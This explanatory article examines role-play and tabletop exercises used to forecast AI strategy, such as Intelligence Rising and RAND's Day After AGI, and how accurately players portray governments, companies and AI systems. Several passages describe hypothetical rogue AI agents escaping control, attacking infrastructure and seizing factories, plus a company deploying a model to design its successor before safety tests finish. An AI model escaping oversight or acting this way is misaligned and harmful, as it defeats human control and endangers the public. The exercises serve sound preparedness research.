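# Role-play as a way to forecast how governments, AI companies and AI systems will act, and how accurately players portray each of them

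## What role-play forecasting is and what counts as an accurate portrayal

A role-play forecast uses the decisions people make when they play a government, company or other actor in a game to predict what that actor will decide. The player is the person taking part, and the role is the government, company or AI system they portray. Armies have used such games since the Prussians developed the wargame in the late 18th century, and businesses, lawyers and teachers of politics later adopted them. In *Role Playing*, a chapter of a forecasting handbook, Armstrong (2001) presented role-play as a method for predicting decisions and set out rules for running it.

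Since 2018, researchers have used role-play games to explore how the United States, China and the leading AI companies would behave as AI systems grow more capable, and outsiders draw conclusions from the results. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), for example, cites simulations from one project, Intelligence Rising, to support a widespread fear that runaway competition will drive companies to adopt unsafe technology. But the choices in those simulations were made by players with cards and dice, so the results support claims about real governments and companies only to the extent that the players chose what the real actors would choose.

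### Why researchers use games for this

Forecasters usually extrapolate from past cases or ask experts. But there are few precedents for a contest over AI systems that can do the work of the people who build them, and Armstrong argues that experts predict poorly when a change lies outside their experience. Experts also struggle to predict a series of reactions. To forecast how a negotiation will end, they must guess one side's offer, the other side's reply, and each response after that, and every guess adds uncertainty. In a role-play, the players produce this series by making each offer and reply in turn.

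*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), which introduced the game behind Intelligence Rising, lists conditions that favour role-play: the outcome depends on several actors who respond to one another, their options are unclear, many large organisations may have to work together, large changes are coming, and the decision-makers are in conflict. AI strategy meets all of these. Another of Armstrong's conditions is that few parties take part, ideally two, because a game with many viewpoints is hard to match to the real situation. AI strategy fits this condition less well, and AI games commonly have four or more teams.

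### How an AI strategy game runs

Most AI strategy games are tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based games where players take on roles and respond to an unfolding scenario. These exercises usually last hours. A facilitator narrates events and decides what each action achieves.

Every player receives a role and a brief. The structured version of the game that Avin and colleagues describe has eight roles: the president and defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of the AI lab at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and at Tencent. Players learn whom they are playing from sheets on each organisation and character. In a home-made variant, *agi development role playing game*, the brief consists of goals, resources and weaknesses, which each group keeps secret from the others. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing for a game by the forecasting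 group AI Futures Project, includes roles for an AI company's safety team and for the press and public. One player may also portray the AI system, as the AI researcher Steven Adler did in a session of that exercise. He writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that a roll of the dice determined his character's values before play began.

The game then proceeds in turns, each standing for one or two years in the games of Avin and colleagues and a few months in Adler's. In each turn, the teams negotiate, choose their secret and open actions, and hear from the facilitator how the world has changed. Under the rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to Intelligence Rising, each team takes two actions a turn, at least one of them in public, and assigns its AI researchers to projects. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to settle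 uncertain actions, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. A game has four to six turns of about half an hour each. In a debrief afterwards, the facilitator reveals what was secret and the players say which choices or rulings they disagreed with.

### One turn, invented for illustration

In a role-play game set in 2029, the facilitator announces that an American company has an AI model that does most of the work of the company's research engineers, and that a Chinese company is a year behind. The players share a global stability score, which stands at 4, and they all lose if it reaches 0.

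The teams negotiate first. The US team asks the American company to let government testers examine the model before release, and the company agrees in return for faster permits for its power plants. The China team asks the US team whether the two countries might inspect each other's largest data centres, and gets no clear answer. Then each team writes down its two actions.

| Team | Open action | Secret action |
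|---|---|---|
| US government | Tightens limits on chip sales to China | Has the military plan around the new model |
| Chinese government | Proposes mutual inspection of data centres | Tries to steal the American company's model |
| American company | Announces the government tests | Sets the model to designing its successor before the tests finish |
| Chinese company | Releases its current model free of charge | Offers large salaries to the American company's researchers |

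The facilitator has to rule on the theft. She thinks China's intelligence services are strong and the company's security is middling, so she gives the China team three dice and decides that one success is enough. Each die fails two times in three, so the chance of success is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. If she had rated the company's security higher and given the team only one die, the chance would have been 33%. The dice show 2, 4 and 5, so the theft succeeds. She passes the China team a note saying it has the model, lowers global stability to 3, and opens the next turn with the news that the Chinese company has caught up. The US team must decide how to respond without knowing why.

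### How choices become a forecast

The players' choices stand in for those of the people they portray. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a simple case in which researchers ask people to play corporate buyers, tell them of a price rise, and use their responses to predict what real buyers will do. In the same way, the invented turn yields the forecast that if Washington tightens chip limits while an American company pulls ahead, Beijing will offer talks and attempt theft at the same time. The theft's success isn't part of the forecast, because the facilitator and the dice determined it, not the players.

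A single session is weak evidence for a forecast. Armstrong treats the share of sessions that end in a decision as the probability of that decision, so if four out of five sessions end in a strike, he forecasts an 80% chance of one. He recommends about ten sessions, half using one written description of the situation and half using another, and more if the results diverge. Outcomes are seldom this easy to count in AI games. Avin and colleagues found it difficult to see patterns across their free-form games because the scenarios differed so much. They also told players that, as a rule of thumb, one in ten of their actions should be one they considered only 10% likely. This suits a game meant to turn up surprises, but it means that any single session may include a choice that the player thought improbable.

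Role-play also differs from two simpler ways of predicting a decision, which can be illustrated with a conflict that the forecasting researcher Kesten Green used in his experiments. In 1975 Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, the flow into Iraq dropped, and both countries massed troops on the border before Saudi Arabia called them to talks. Someone who reads these facts and predicts what will happen, without any formal method, is using unaided judgement. Someone who first imagines the dispute from Syria's position and then from Iraq's, and predicts each side's decision on that basis, is using role thinking (Green and Armstrong, 2009, *Role thinking*). In the role-play method, called simulated interaction, some people play Iraq and others play Syria, they meet and argue, and their joint outcome is the forecast (Green, 2005, *Game theory, simulated interaction,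 and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*). In Green and Armstrong's comparison, simulated interaction was right about twice as often as role thinking.

In an AI strategy game, as in simulated interaction, the players deal with one another. But Green's role-players faced one conflict that ended in one decision, whereas an AI game runs for several turns, with a facilitator making rulings between them. Success in the simpler exercise counts in favour of the method, but it is much weaker evidence that what the players have arrived at by turn five is accurate.

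### Three sources of error

Suppose that the real 2029 comes and Beijing steals nothing. The game could have gone wrong through the player, the facilitator or the scenario.

The player may have misportrayed the role. Portrayal accuracy is how closely a player's choices match those the real actor makes, or would make, in the same situation. The player on the China team may know little about how Chinese leaders decide, or may fall into mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign or opposing actor reasons as you do. Or he may just be trying to win. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins if one of its powers (military, cyber, budget or soft power) stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Stealing a model could therefore be a good move even if Beijing would not do it.

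It is also unsettled whether players should act as they themselves would in the role or as they believe the real person would. Armstrong cites work by Kipper and Har-Even showing that the choice can change outcomes substantially. He advises running some sessions each way and trusting the forecast less if the results differ. AI games tend towards the second approach. The slides tell players to embody the character, and players in the games of Avin and colleagues acted on their own model of the actor. Good acting will not correct a wrong model, although pressure from the other teams' moves may still draw out a reaction that the player would not have predicted just by thinking about the situation.

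The facilitator may have misjudged the consequences. Avin and colleagues write that results in the free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", her picture of how technology and politics work. They tried to keep that picture sound by following the research literature and inviting objections in the debrief. The designers later fixed more of the rulings in advance, with written rules for powers, resources and action results. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, these rules made sessions more consistent and less dependent on an expert facilitator. But a rule that overrates Chinese espionage distorts every session in the same direction, not just those run by one mistaken facilitator, and the repetition makes the mistake look like a finding.

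Finally, the scenario may be false. In Adler's session, players had to accept that AI improved at the pace of the AI 2027 forecast, which has superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The event listing for the same exercise describes a slower course, starting in January 2028 with an AI that codes as well as its company's best engineers. Avin and colleagues say that their own sped-up timeline is an assumption and that experts disagree about it, and they stress this in every debrief. A player could portray China's leaders accurately and still produce a useless forecast if the scenario's conditions never arise. At best, the game gives a conditional forecast of what an actor would do if AI developed as it does in the scenario.

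These errors compound, since each turn starts from the results of the last. Errors in portrayal add up even without the others. If each of four teams independently had an 80% chance of choosing as its real counterpart would, all four would do so in only about 41% of turns.

### Three standards of accuracy

Under the strictest standard, which Green (2002) used in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, accuracy is the proportion of forecasts that match what the actual parties decided. He had students play the parties in real conflicts, disguising any conflict that people might recognise, and compared the results with the record. This score shows whether the method predicts real decisions and how much better it does than guessing. In the Euphrates dispute, for example, the list had three possible decisions, so a random pick would be right a third of the time. The score is weaker evidence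 that each party was portrayed accurately, because a too gentle Iraq and a too stubborn Syria might together reach the settlement that the real governments reached. The standard can also be applied only after the real decision has been made.

Researchers can compare a portrayal with the real group's stated views. They ask members of the group what they believe or would do, ask outsiders to answer as that group, and measure the gap. This shows whether players know what the group says about itself, but not whether the group would act accordingly. Armstrong points out that people asked about their intentions may not know how they would decide, especially when the change is large, and may conceal what they intend when the subject is delicate. Both problems would arise in asking a government about its plans for a rival's most valuable technology.

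The remaining measure is the plausibility rating, in which observers judge whether a portrayal looks realistic. Armstrong calls this quality face validity and distinguishes it from predictive validity. Observers can catch crude mistakes, such as a US president who spends money without approval from Congress. But a portrayal can look realistic without being accurate. In a study by Orne and colleagues that Armstrong cites, observers could not tell hypnotised people from people pretending to be hypnotised. Observers also judge by their own expectations, which may be the same as the players'.

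They can err in the other direction too. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of generating companies to forecast how generators would behave in a newly competitive market. The behaviour in the role-play clashed so badly with the executives' beliefs about the market that they ignored it. The company's general manager for electricity trading told Green in an interview that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one man's recollection, and companies have less reason to talk about role-plays they were right to ignore. Still, a panel of those executives would have given an accurate portrayal a poor rating.

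The accuracy of portrayals in AI games can mostly be judged only by plausibility ratings. When a session begins in January 2028, no one can check a player's portrayal of the Chinese government against what that government actually does, and no cabinet publishes what it would do if it learned that a rival had stolen a model. Some early games were set as early as 2020, so parts of their scenarios can now be compared with real events, but the decisions that matter most to their designers, about AI more capable than any now in use, are still in the future. Facilitators have the most evidence for rating plausibility because they have watched many different people play the same few roles, but they are not neutral, since they also made the rulings those players were responding to.

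## What facilitators of Intelligence Rising observed about their players

The designers of Intelligence Rising say they were the first to report results from games about the future of AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, that three of its four authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A preprint was released in October 2024 (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). Most of the study is about races, treaties and stolen research, and only two paragraphs discuss role-play itself. The other evidence about the players comes from a table of recurring events and passing remarks on how particular teams behaved.

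### From a free-form exercise to a structured game

The game grew out of a 2017 visit by Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He and two researchers there, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, tried a role-play about the future of AI, which CSER says "did not end well". Over the next two years Avin developed the exercise with James Fox, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies AI forecasting. By early 2020 Avin and colleagues had tested it at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each.

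A five-day workshop in 2019 produced the first fully structured version of Intelligence Rising. During the pandemic, the designers moved the game to shared slides and chat channels, and in-person play resumed in 2022. They added ready-made policy options in 2023, but the study excludes games that used them.

Several rules affect what players do in their roles. A team can win by building up a lead in one of its powers or by safely developing "radically transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. If a team develops such a system without enough safety research, everyone loses. A dice roll usually decides whether the system is safe.

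Every two turns (four years in the game), the facilitator also rolls for a US presidential election, taking into account events such as mass unemployment or foreign interference. A US team that wants to nationalise an AI company must pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The China team has an easier path because the facilitators regard nationalisation as acceptable in China. When teams sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it will comply or defect.

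Even with these rules, facilitators had to make many decisions on the spot. They differed, for example, over how to handle nationalisation and how to decide whether an advanced system was safe.

The designers also chose which companies to include. In the games studied, players played Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. By March 2025, according to Axios, they might play OpenAI or DeepSeek instead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that their focus on the largest firms missed the start-ups that were producing many of the best AI systems. Such a game could therefore omit the most important company even if players portrayed the others perfectly.

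### Who played, and who was watching

Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, 7 in the US, 3 in Belgium, 2 in Sweden, and 1 each in France and Singapore. The other 8 were fully remote. None took place in China. Location is only a rough guide to nationality, but the facilitators describe their players as mostly younger, more educated and more affluent people from Europe and North America.

Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups:

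- 7 for think tanks or charities
- 7 for university courses
- 6 for student groups
- 6 for training courses outside universities
- 4 for AI companies
- 3 for academic groups
- 2 for insurance companies
- 3 for others

This list has no separate category for government departments, although officials have played the game at some point. *Science 2030*, an essay by Brammer, Vora and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the charity that now runs Intelligence Rising, reports more than 250 participants to date, some of them from governments.

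Most groups knew a good deal about AI. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and in at least 25 games they made up more than half of the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the players' actions more realistic. It probably did for some roles, since someone who works at an AI company has a good idea of what a lab can build in a year and what its staff would refuse to do. But that person may know no more than any newspaper reader about how China's leaders would decide whether to blockade Taiwan. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many players had experience of Chinese government or business.

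The facilitators may not be able to tell an accurate portrayal of the Chinese government from one that merely sounds right. Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. All three know the field of AI strategy well, but their doctorates are in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, and none lists any training in Chinese politics. They also missed some of the play in online games, because teams negotiated in parallel video chats and private messages.

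The facilitators kept limited records. The team encouraged them to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes, such as espionage and treaties, had featured. They completed it for 17 of the 43 games (40%) and had to rely on memory for the other 26, sometimes helped by a report they had written for the client. The paper's description of the form doesn't mention any question about how well people played their roles.

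To pool these recollections, the fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each then listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how facilitating had changed their outlook. The three facilitators met to group their answers on a virtual board and agree on labels for the groups. The role-play findings come from the question about changed outlooks. They are impressions formed over four years, and nobody counted how often players portrayed a role well or badly.

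Writing the lists separately made it harder for one facilitator's memory to sway the others, but the three were not independent witnesses, since they had been exchanging lessons throughout the period. The study acknowledges this. It also notes that the facilitators designed the game and may have pushed its stories in particular directions, that the three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that all three co-wrote it.

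### What they concluded about role-play

The facilitators report that many players, most of whom came from the US and Europe, were much more comfortable portraying Western actors than China or Chinese AI companies. They say it is unclear whether more confident portrayals were also more accurate. They also found that even US citizens were not adept at switching quickly between portraying a president of one party and a president of the other.

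The observation about comfort is the easiest to trust, because a facilitator can see whether a player hesitates. But it may lump together roles that differ. In the early games, Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but not many had the same understanding of technology chief executives or heads of AI labs. A European student might therefore be comfortable playing the president but not the head of Alphabet, though both are Western roles.

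The facilitators reported that they couldn't tell whether confident players portrayed their roles more accurately. They didn't ask players how confident they were, and they had no real decisions to compare the portrayals with. The study therefore doesn't show whether a player's confidence is a reason to trust the portrayal.

The observation about presidents concerns how quickly players can change roles. An election falls between two half-hour turns. A player who may have spent an hour as a Democratic president, making promises to the China team and bargaining with Alphabet, must then play a Republican who never made those promises. Someone who fails at this might have portrayed the Republican well from the start of the game. Experiments on how well people can answer as their political opponents come closer to isolating how hard the portrayal itself is.

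Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite players' difficulty portraying presidents to support their doubts about whether confident players are accurate. The difficulty shows that people who have followed US politics all their lives can still portray a president badly. But the paper doesn't report how confident those players felt, so it doesn't show whether confidence is linked to accuracy.

Over the years, the facilitators also saw their players learn more about AI risk and become better able to portray different actors confidently. They do not claim that the portrayals became more accurate, and their own doubts about confidence are a reason not to infer it. Later portrayals of China may have sounded more accurate to the facilitators just because players had begun to read the same papers on AI races that they had. The facilitators do report that, because players knew more, games came to focus on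 the harder problems of races and coordination.

### How players portrayed each role

The table collects the study's remarks on the four main roles. Its last column lists features of the game that may have encouraged the players' behaviour, regardless of what they believed about the real actors.

| Role | What players typically did | What the game contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Kept a steady course, put research into AI safety and raised safety with US companies, but also spied on rivals and sometimes moved against Taiwan | No elections, and an easier path to nationalising companies |
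| Chinese company | Acted as one with its government and rarely broke its commitments to it | Easy nationalisation, although the facilitator presented company and government as separate teams |
| US government | Courted US companies, spent actions on winning elections and responded late to problems caused by AI | Elections every two turns, and extra checks on nationalisation |
| US company | Urged governments to take safety seriously while cutting corners, and often acted behind its own government's back | Secret actions, and victory for developing transformative AI safely |

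The merging of Chinese companies with the state seems to reflect the players' own beliefs. The two Chinese teams spent most of their turns planning together at one table, although nobody had told them to. This is good evidence of what a largely Western group of players thinks about Tencent's relationship with Beijing. People who study Chinese companies are better placed to judge whether Tencent would really be so obedient.

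The US companies' behavior is harder to explain by the players' own views. Many players came from backgrounds concerned with AI safety, and as company heads they spoke about its importance. Yet no team chose to delay deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. These players seem to have acted against their own convictions, as good role-players should when their character would act differently.

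But the timing may also explain why players refused to delay. Teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn, when a company that waited would get no credit for its patience before the session ended and might lose to a rival. A real company would still exist the following year. The refusal to delay may therefore reflect competitive pressure that real companies also face, or just the fact that the game was nearly over. Deception is also hard to interpret. It was common among all kinds of actors in most games, which isn't surprising when the rules provide for secret actions.

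The facilitators sometimes treat the limits of players on government teams as a lesson about governments. These players often struggled to think of inventive regulation, and the facilitators conclude that governments need outside experts to advise them early. That may be good advice, but the observation doesn't support it. A student with half an hour to regulate an AI industry may run out of ideas when a ministry with lawyers and several months would not.

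The facilitators also saw direct evidence that players' own backgrounds influenced how they played their roles. Technical players concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, which the facilitators acknowledge may have reflected the players' personal biases or a cynical bid for soft power. If an engineer and a lawyer would play the same government differently, a forecast based on the game depends partly on who was given the role.

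Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that the quality of portrayals affects outcomes. They report that when both governments stayed largely out of the race, US companies tended to pull ahead while neglecting safety, and this sometimes provoked a violent response from China. When players portrayed the leaders of the US or China "more realistically", races more often led to last-minute negotiations, which usually failed. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not explain how they decided which portrayals were realistic. If facilitators expect real leaders to negotiate under pressure, they will tend to rate players who negotiate as realistic, and that alone would produce the pattern.

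### What to make of the varied Republican presidents

When the US presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other countries could no longer rely on agreements with the US, and the game tended to end badly. The amount of disruption usually depended on how players portrayed the new president, which varied a great deal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this variety reflects real uncertainty about what a Republican president would do. They take it as further evidence that US political stability is critical for reducing the risks of AI.

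Players who don't know how a Republican administration works would produce the same variety. Suppose ten players, each playing a newly elected Republican president, have to decide whether to keep an AI treaty with China, and five keep it and five tear it up. We couldn't tell from the split alone whether the real decision is a toss-up, or whether any real Republican president would tear up the treaty and half of the players don't know that.

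The facilitators remarked that even US citizens find it hard to become a president of the other party in the middle of a game. This supports ignorance as an explanation for the variety in how players portrayed presidents, because players who find the switch hard will often improvise, and people improvise differently. The presidents also took office in different situations. One might inherit a stable treaty and another a cyberwar, and the same real president would act differently in each. So some of the variety may have come from the situation rather than the president's character.

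A better test would put the same situation to people who have worked for Republican administrations. If their decisions varied as widely as the other players' did, that would support the authors' reading. If they mostly agreed, the earlier variety would look more like the players' ignorance, unless the insiders all shared the same mistake. It would also help to know how much portrayals of Democratic presidents varied in the same situation. The study reports neither comparison.

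Gruetzemacher repeated the broader point about US politics in March 2025, telling Axios that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". He may well be right, but his remark is weak evidence for the game's accuracy, because the designers built regular changes of power into only the US role.

### What to make of China as a careful winner

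Running the games also changed the facilitators' own views. Although they describe themselves as researchers strongly committed to Western values, they write that they have become more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially under an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of Western states.

The facilitators observed that players in the Chinese government role tended to prioritize aligned AI, meaning systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend. As a result, when China won, the players had often reduced safety risks as far as possible. The authors argue that if Western countries lost the race but kept their autonomy and values, the result would still be far better than a global catastrophe.

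That last claim is a value judgement, but the claim that China would take care is a prediction about the Chinese government. The only support for it here is the behaviour of players who were mostly Western and often worried about AI risk. A player with that worry would probably spend heavily on safety when put in charge of a state that can direct its companies and never faces an election, even if the real leaders in Beijing cared little about safety.

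The same sort of people played the US companies, and in that role they cut corners. If players had just followed their own convictions, the companies should have been careful too, so the role must have changed how they behaved. But a change of role also changes a player's position. A US company has a domestic competitor, and it can't use the same research capacity for both safety and staying ahead. The Chinese government has authority over its main company and more freedom to plan for the long term.

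So the games lend some support to the claim that a state with central control and steady leadership can more easily invest in AI safety if it wants to. They aren't evidence that China wants to, because the players chose that motive themselves.

China in these games was careful about AI safety but not especially peaceful. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan and led the Chinese military to seize the island's leading chip factories. The agreement that would make a Chinese victory acceptable to the facilitators was also hard to reach. Only a few games produced a deal to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, and defections were common in those games.

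### A player who asked to be China

One player's written account of an online game that Gruetzemacher facilitated shows how many motives can shape a portrayal. Two people played the US, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The China player had played before and expected the others, who came from an AI safety training programme, to be kind and to want the story to end well even while playing hard-headed politicians. So he asked for China and planned to outmanoeuvre them. He admitted that he enjoyed acting out his competitive side, but he also hoped to teach the others to be careful about cooperating with ruthless actors.

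The China player planned to appear cooperative while secretly building up power. He first thought of building AI capability but switched to cyber power because China started with 5 points of it and the US with 4, which gave China a head start towards a winning lead. Meanwhile, the US negotiated a treaty that halted most research on more capable AI. A first draft required China to sign a no-hacking agreement and give up a point of cyber power. The China player left that line out when he posted the revised draft, and the US player, short of time, signed without noticing.

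Later, with China close to a winning lead in cyber power, the US agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons. Alphabet instead began openly developing human-level AI, in breach of the treaty. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers. The China player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator told him privately that other countries would condone military force. China then won. It spent years checking that its AI system was safe, and used it to establish Chinese rule over the world.

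Judged by its outcome alone, this game would fit the facilitators' pattern of a China that wins and takes safety seriously. But by his own account, China's player pursued cyber power because of the scoring rules, negotiated as he did because of what he expected from these particular opponents, and used military force after a prompt from the facilitator. None of these moves is a sound basis for predicting how Beijing would behave.

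He thought the mixture of friendly gestures and quiet opportunism in his portrayal resembled how Chinese officials have acted in recent decades. But he guessed that he had focused too much on influence abroad, because real Chinese politicians care more about keeping their positions at home. The published rules would have done little to prevent this, because they give the Chinese leadership nothing comparable to a US election.

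One US player realised afterwards that he had alternated between modelling a real administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated the government. Late in the game, when the US had a populist president, his team offered to submit unconditionally to Chinese leadership. It is hard to imagine any US president doing this, let alone a populist one. The facilitator gave the proposal a very low chance of success, and it failed on the dice roll. The episode illustrates how hard it is for players to switch to portraying a new president between turns. It also shows that a facilitator can use the odds to correct a portrayal, which makes the outcome more plausible but means the decision is not really the player's any more.

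The participants wrote about a single game after they knew how it had ended, so we can't tell from their accounts how often players act from such motives. But the accounts do show that facilitators can miss these motives, because a player who is cautious out of conviction may make the same moves as one who is cautious in order to win.

### What an evaluation of the players could add

Surveys would reveal some of these motives. CSER describes an evaluation programme that uses surveys before and after play, observation during the game and facilitator assessments, and promises a series of publications "shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that separate research based on surveys and interviews is under way. No results seem to have appeared by October 2026.

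That research is meant to measure how the game influences players, and might show, for instance, whether they leave more convinced that AI could transform society. This matters to the designers, who built Intelligence Rising mainly for teaching, but players can learn a great deal from a game while portraying China badly. To learn about accuracy, the team would have to ask different questions. Players could state their confidence in a role before the game starts, and specialists on that actor could then judge the written moves without knowing who made them. The specialists would still be rating plausibility, but they would know the actor well and have no stake in the game.

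The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has also applied the method to other subjects. Brammer and colleagues describe a game it designed with Google DeepMind about how AI may affect science and society. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*, the announcement of a conference session, presents this game as a way to test ideas about the next five years of AI in science. To check their own findings, Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run AI role-plays, including in other parts of the world and with other kinds of players, so that researchers can compare the lessons.

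## Other AI games: officials playing officials, and people playing an AI system

Few people who played Intelligence Rising can have held the office they portrayed. In some other AI games, current and former officials play officials, so they are much closer to their roles. In others, a person plays an AI system that is supposed to be more capable than any human, which is the role furthest from the player's experience. If experience of a role makes a portrayal more accurate, forecasts from the officials' games should be the most reliable and forecasts of what the AI would do the least.

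### US officials advising an imaginary president

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of two-hour tabletop exercises called Day After AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser. In each of two turns, the players learn of a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do.

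Rich Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the exercises, counted 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to 13 or 14 players per session. RAND now claims on the web page for the series, *"Day After" AGI Games*, to have run hundreds of sessions.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four of these sessions, which took place over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which are now spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories. The four groups of players differed a great deal:

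| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Across the four sessions, 17 of the 50 players had government experience. They included former deputy secretaries and serving officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth session consisted entirely of people with government experience.

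The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second turn, every group tried to attack the AI agents, proposing anything from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also thought cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital.

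This agreement is informative because the groups had such different experience. The third had eleven analysts and one person from government, and the fourth had eleven people from government and no analysts, yet both wanted to counterattack and to work with Beijing. In broad terms, analysts seem to portray the committee much as officials do. But all four groups received nearly the same briefing and the same prepared options, which may have led them to the same advice. Smith and colleagues also report mainly which topics came up and in how many sessions, so readers couldn't tell if, for example, officials were slower than analysts to recommend force.

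RAND asked its players, even the officials, for "light roleplay", in which they represent the interests and responsibilities of a post but needn't act like anyone who has held it. It didn't ask them to predict what the people now in office would do, so the game forecasts at best what a generic secretary of state would advise. RAND also looked for players whose offices dealt with AI or national security, or who had shown an interest in AI, whereas a real committee might include members who have given the subject little thought.

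The players' own opinions also affected what they recommended. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Players who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. So to forecast a real committee's advice, RAND would need players who share the members' beliefs about AI as well as their experience of government.

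In a later set of ten sessions with 119 participants, the crisis was a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that the players' advice depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, and whether they would rather restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Here again, two people in the same post could make these judgements about AI and biology differently. The capability players most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning.

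Notetakers recorded the issues players raised and the capabilities and plans they wished for, and RAND analysts picked out the common themes. Smith and colleagues didn't check the portrayals against anything, for example by comparing the advice with the records of a real committee or by asking former principals who hadn't played to rate it.

Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and a list of missing capabilities can be useful even if the players misjudged their roles. But preparation depends on forecasts too. For example, the players wanted a back channel to Beijing for use against a rogue AI, which is worth building only if the real officials on both sides would use it. RAND researchers have also begun to use the exercises as evidence for broader conclusions. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven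 (2026) draw on five of the exercises, along with interviews and published research, to work out how businesses and civil society could help manage the risks of AI.

### European officials, and people playing their own kind of organisation

RAND's European arm has run similar exercises with a higher proportion of officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three, one each with policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded and publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released a model with the same capabilities, few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government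 lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem instead of responding. They had no independent way to evaluate the model, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. To act against the developer, the government would have had to admit its failure and accept the consequences of opposing a national champion. Afterwards, the officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance, their own technical staff and faster ways to communicate with other countries.

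Their hesitation is one of the more credible forecasts from these games, because it came from gaps that the players knew from their own work. If a government really has no threshold for declaring an AI crisis, its ministers will probably argue about one during the crisis. The political decisions are less certain, because a senior official may have watched many ministers weigh the embarrassment of abandoning a project they had championed, but has never had to face the voters over it herself. The published summary of the three exercises mentions no check of how accurately the players portrayed their roles.

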